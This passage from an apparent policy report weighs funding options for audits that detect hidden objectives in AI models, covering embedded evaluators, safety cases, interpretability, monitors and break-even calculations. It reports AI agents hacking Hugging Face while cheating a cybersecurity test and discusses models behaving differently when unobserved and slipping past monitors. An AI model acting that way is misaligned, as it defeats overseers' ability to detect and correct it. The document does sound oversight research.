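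Both results assume that the developer controls the training and wants to deceive the auditors. If auditors supply the random numbers, or can verify where they came from, the white-box construction no longer works. Auditors with that access would examine how the developer made the model as well as the model itself, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want training records at their higher levels. The results also do not establish how often ordinary training produces an equally well-hidden objective. If an honest developer's model acquires an objective by accident, nobody has planted a secret pattern or deliberately made the objective hard to find.

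Users may also be able to remove a hidden behaviour without detecting it. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues proved that this is possible for some simple kinds of mathematical task, even when the behaviour is undetectable. The training that restored performance in Taylor and colleagues' exercise had a similar effect on language models, though without a proof that it always works.

How much these theorems limit the foundation depends on what it wants an audit to establish. If auditors have only black-box access and the foundation doesn't trust the developer, it can't expect an audit to establish that a system has no hidden behaviour at all. It could instead ask whether the system has any objective on a stated list, and give auditors access to the weights and to training records that they have verified. No known theorem rules that out, but the exercises with planted objectives don't show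 that auditors can do it reliably yet.

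## Which searches for better AI evaluation methods are worth paying for?

Auditors of AI developers will soon have customers who are required by law to hire them. On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act otherwise follows California and New York laws, which do not require an audit. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states together make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market.

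The act does not require the kind of audit the foundation wants to develop. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses its internal controls. A developer whose model has an unintended objective could pass the audit, as long as the developer ran the tests it had promised.

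Auditors could still use a new method in these audits, because they must follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which can change. But a three-year project that starts in January 2027 would finish too late for at least the first two annual audits.

### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether their controls and monitoring work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that, according to AI companies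 and outside evaluators, the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and the same internal tools as its own risk evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. The lack of architectural details could hamper an audit that depends on a model's internal workings.

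OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for working against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims come close to what the foundation wants to know. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's, but OpenAI can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds and choose which staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

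A funder can learn a lot from these assessments for free, because Apollo has said it will report which questions it couldn't assess. If Apollo couldn't answer a question because it lacked access, a research grant won't help much. There is a better case for paying for new methods when it had access and still couldn't answer.

OpenAI has also proposed that developers make a safety case before they continue certain kinds of training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, applies the idea earlier than deployment, to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scored well. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational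 north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, someone outside the training team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the argument. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds above which training stops. A developer could adopt such a threshold now, but nobody has a reliable way to choose it, because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse.

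### Comparing the lines of research

Five lines of research could help auditors do more. The waiting times below are rough judgements that assume steady funding:

| Research line | What success would provide | Progress so far | Likely wait | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits based on interpretability | Evidence of an objective from a model's internal workings | Simple detectors in use; uneven help to auditors | Partial tools now; no credible date for full understanding | Training that removes the visible signs of an objective |
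| Automated auditors | Frequent, cheap investigations | Agents find many planted behaviours but make serious errors | One to three years for dependable help | Agents that misread evidence; models that learn the tests |
| Formal guarantees | Proof that a precisely stated property always holds | Proofs about small, carefully written programs | A few years for parts of a sandbox; unknown for a language model | A property that nobody can state precisely |
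| Cooperative evaluation | Tests that work even when the model knows about them | Mostly theory | Unknown | A model that gains by hiding something |
| Hardware verification | Proof of what a developer trained or ran | Small demonstrations | Late 2027 at the earliest | Computing on undeclared chips |

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Some of its simpler tools already work well enough for daily use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs detectors on a model's activations for every piece of text the model generates, and passes possible problems to automated investigators. An audit for any unintended objective would have to detect much more. *The Argument* points out that researchers need to calibrate the tools for such an audit on cases where a model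 would really deceive them, which are the hardest to produce in a controlled setting.

Automated auditors have a more obvious path to improvement, since each new generation of AI can do the same job better. They are also needed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The outside researchers who investigated had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

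A modest grant could pay for measuring that weakness. Researchers could build a large collection of models, some with planted objectives and many harmless, then count how often an automated auditor misses an objective or raises a false alarm. They would have to keep part of the collection secret, because published tests end up in the data that developers use to train later models. They should also have one person design the test and another try to break it. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) argues for this separation, and for always expecting someone to exploit a test, using the example of Volkswagen. In 2015 American regulators found that the company's cars had been switching to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests, and on the road emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

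Formal guarantees look most promising for the software around a model. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matched its specification. A similar proof about part of a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run a model, would hold no matter how capable the model was, as long as the hardware behaved as the proof assumed. But nobody can yet define "has no unintended objective" precisely enough to prove that it is true of a language model.

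Cooperative evaluation is cheap to explore because most of the open questions are theoretical. A few small grants would be enough until someone finds conditions under which a model with something to hide would still benefit from being honest.

Hardware verification addresses a different question from the foundation's, but other plans depend on it. OpenAI recently proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Verification could let outsiders trust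 the figures, but it could not fix these weaknesses in the measure.

Interpretability and automated auditing both fail if a model can tell when scrutiny is low and behaves differently then, and *The Argument* extends this worry to every method that relies on observing a model. A proof about a sandbox or a record of which chips ran which program does not depend on how the model behaves when watched. A funder making several grants should therefore put some money into research on such proofs and records, even if it thinks each is less likely to produce the foundation's audit.

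On present evidence, automated auditing is the strongest candidate for one large grant. Researchers can measure its progress within months, partial success is useful, and the test collections would still be useful even if the first automated auditors failed. The main argument against funding it is that AI companies also want better automated auditors and may build them anyway. A public funder should therefore pay for what the companies have least reason to produce, such as independent test collections and published counts of false alarms.

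### The dispute over interpretability

Leading researchers disagree about how much interpretability can achieve. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced a "pragmatic" turn. After years of trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, working out in detail what their parts compute, the team planned to choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, measure progress on tasks with checkable answers, and try simple methods before complicated ones. It encouraged other researchers to do the same.

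Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied the same month that the ambitious goal of fully understanding networks was still worth pursuing. He argued that several explanations can fit the same behaviour, and that knowing the mechanism can show which is right. For instance, a model that is honest and one that is waiting for a chance to deceive may give identical answers. Gao also expected real understanding to carry over to future models better than techniques that happen to work on today's.

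Gao's group has made some progress. It trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each part connected to few others. The researchers could then isolate small circuits that carried out simple tasks, and check that a circuit still worked when they disabled the rest of the network. But these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. The result therefore shows that researchers can build some networks they understand, but not whether they can understand the ones companies sell.

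Much of the disagreement is about where to put the next researcher or dollar, so both sides could be right about the science. Pragmatic work steadily produces partial results, while the ambitious programme might deliver little until it has solved most of the problem. Suppose the ambitious programme has a 20 per cent chance of success by 2040 but only 1 per cent by 2029. A funder who needs an audit before 2029 should follow Nanda, while one who expects AI systems to need auditing for decades might reasonably follow Gao.

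Neither position rests on a proof that the ambitious methods are impossible. Nanda's team changed course because the ambitious work had progressed more slowly than it had hoped. Slow progress is evidence that the work is difficult, but only weak evidence that it is infeasible. Each side also has a stake in its own programme. A funder could ask both to agree on a test, such as whether auditors with a circuit-level description of a model find its planted objective more often than auditors who spend the same money on prompting it. If auditors using the ambitious methods keep doing worse and the methods stay expensive, the case for funding them with a near deadline weakens.

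### Who already pays

Public money for this research is still modest. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and by early 2026 contributions from governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI, had raised the total to £27 million. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop AI with mathematical guarantees. ARIA has since shifted the programme's emphasis from developing specialised AI systems towards general mathematical tools for specifying and checking them, as mainstream models improved quickly.

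Private sums are larger, but they aren't only for new ways to audit. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in AI safety, which covers much more than that, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. There is also commercial interest in interpretability. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

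A funder should expect little credit for work that AI companies would have paid for anyway. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Interpretability tools that help developers find faults in training therefore have ready buyers, but fewer would buy a test that might embarrass them.

Independent funding can also reduce conflicts of interest. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a business group together. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year. A foundation that paid these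 costs would let evaluators refuse a developer's terms, even if the funding led to no new method.

### A $50 million decision

Suppose a government is considering a $50 million programme to develop the foundation's audit. Its advisers estimate a 0.3 chance that the audit is feasible, a 0.15 chance that the programme succeeds in time if the audit is feasible, and a 0.5 chance that developers adopt the audit if it is ready. The chance that the programme produces the benefit is then 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.5, or 0.0225. The programme breaks even only if a working audit that developers adopt is worth at least $50 million divided by 0.0225, or about $2.2 billion.

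The audit would have to save about 222 lives, at the $10 million that American agencies assign to each, or lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about 0.22 percentage points. Neither seems absurd for an audit of systems that millions of people use, but either would have to be an improvement on what would have happened without the programme.

Because the calculation multiplies the three probabilities, halving any of them doubles the break-even value. The most important input is therefore the one that could be furthest from the truth:

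| Input | Middle estimate | Plausible range | Break-even value across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audit is feasible | 0.3 | 0.15–0.5 | $4.4 billion to $1.3 billion |
| The programme succeeds in time, if it is feasible | 0.15 | 0.03–0.25 | $11.1 billion to $1.3 billion |
| Developers adopt it, if it is ready | 0.5 | 0.25–0.8 | $4.4 billion to $1.4 billion |

The chance of success in time matters most because nobody knows how much work remains. In Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, if a field has already spent $40 million and might need up to $10 billion in total, another $50 million has about a 15 per cent chance of success. That chance rises to 25 per cent if a total of $1 billion would certainly be enough. If the field has already spent $500 million without success and might still need up to $10 billion in total, the chance is only about 3 per cent. These figures ignore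 the deadline, so the true chances could be lower.

The advisers should therefore ask how much earlier work counts as an attempt on this problem. Interpretability researchers have already done a good deal of work, but much of it aimed to understand small parts of networks, and it is debatable how much of that was a search for this audit. The advisers should also ask what result the team expects after the first year, since a team that cannot name one probably has no basis for its schedule.

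Better evidence about adoption is cheaper to get. The government could ask the companies whether they would use an audit with a stated rate of false alarms, and ask Illinois what would lead auditors to regard it as best practice. The government could also require adoption by law. If adoption were certain, the overall chance of success would double to 4.5 per cent and the break-even value would halve to $1.1 billion. This might cost less than doubling the chance of a scientific breakthrough.

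Funding the programme in stages improves the terms further. Suppose the first $5 million of work would identify an infeasible audit half the time and never reject a feasible one. The government would then have a 35 per cent chance of saving the other $45 million, which lowers the programme's expected cost to about $34 million and the break-even value to about $1.5 billion. However, if the programme has a 5 per cent chance of leading developers to drop a precaution, and dropping it would cost $1 billion if no audit becomes available, the break-even value for the unstaged programme rises to about $4.4 billion.

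### Should the funder wait for automated researchers?

If AI systems will soon do research much more cheaply than people, $50 million might achieve more next year than now. Cottier reports that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the level. Research also needs experiments, computing power and judgement, so its total cost will fall more slowly, but even a small fraction of that decline would let the same money pay for significantly more research.

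In the field that has spent $40 million and might need up to $10 billion, spending another $50 million now has a 15 per cent chance of producing an audit, if one is feasible. If the same money would buy twice as much research a year from now, that chance would rise to 23 per cent, and the funder should wait if an audit that arrives a year later would keep more than about 65 per cent of its value. If it would buy ten times as much, the chance would rise to 47 per cent, and the funder should wait if the later audit would keep more than about 31 per cent of its value.

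The case for waiting depends on people being able to trust what automated researchers produce. Greenblatt's experience in August gives reason for doubt, although it involved only one investigation and newer models may do better. Someone must check an AI agent's report that an audit works, because a mistaken or dishonest agent could produce a method with the same blind spot the audit was meant to remove. Checking is easier where a computer can verify the answer, as with a formal proof, or where researchers already know it, as with a planted objective.

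The funder can spend part of the budget now on private test collections, harmless control models and tools for checking proofs, which would make automated research more trustworthy when it becomes cheap. It has better reason to delay routine work that the next generation of agents will probably do well, such as searching through thousands of variations of a known detector. It should also set a date to reconsider the delay, so that it does not keep waiting for cheaper research.

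Falling prices also tighten the deadline. When a capability first appears, only a few companies may be able to afford to use it, but Cottier warns that it can soon become cheap enough for many people. If an audit becomes available only after that, auditors will have more systems to examine and will be able to count on fewer developers to cooperate.

### Spending on measures that need no new method

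A funder could pay for precautions that already exist instead of looking for a new audit. A sandbox limits what a model can do whatever its objective is. Incident reports help other developers avoid the same failure, and the engrossed Illinois bill requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, $50 million would also pay for roughly 80 to 170 of their lowest-level audits.

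Developers are already using several of these precautions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out so it can find weaknesses. OpenAI has also paused training and held back GPT‑6.1 Astra. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. Slower development reduces risk even if nobody ever learns to detect an unintended objective.

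*The Argument* supports this approach by comparing AI systems with people. Employers cannot reliably test whether an employee will embezzle, so they rely on monitoring, reputation, gradual trust and the separation of duties. If spending $50 million on such measures for AI would bring $150 million of benefits, the audit would have to be worth about $6.7 billion, instead of $2.2 billion, to be the better choice.

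Supporters of research can reply that outside money would often add little to these measures. Help Net Security reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computation it covers. Monitoring $250 million worth of computation would therefore cost as much as the $50 million programme. Developers have the money and a strong reason to protect their own systems, so a government that paid part of the bill might only save them the expense. It would do better to pay for work that no developer can do alone, such as staffing an office to read and follow up incident reports.

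OpenAI accepts that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. A model that works for customers needs access to files, software and often the internet, and OpenAI writes that alignment and controls on the wider system become increasingly important as that access grows. At that point a developer would benefit most from knowing whether its model has an unintended objective, which security measures cannot reveal.

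Slower development may depend on new methods. OpenAI says it paused its training despite the competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposes requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of ability, but leaves open how this would be enforced. A company or country will be more willing to slow down if it can check that its rivals have done so. Funders who favour slower development therefore have a reason to support hardware verification, which could provide that check.

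Delay would in turn make research more valuable. If slower development gave the $50 million programme enough time to raise its chance of success from 0.15 to 0.25, the break-even value would fall from $2.2 billion to $1.3 billion. A government that can influence the pace of development should therefore consider delay and research funding together. Otherwise, it should base its estimate on the time developers are likely to allow, even if the research team asks for longer.
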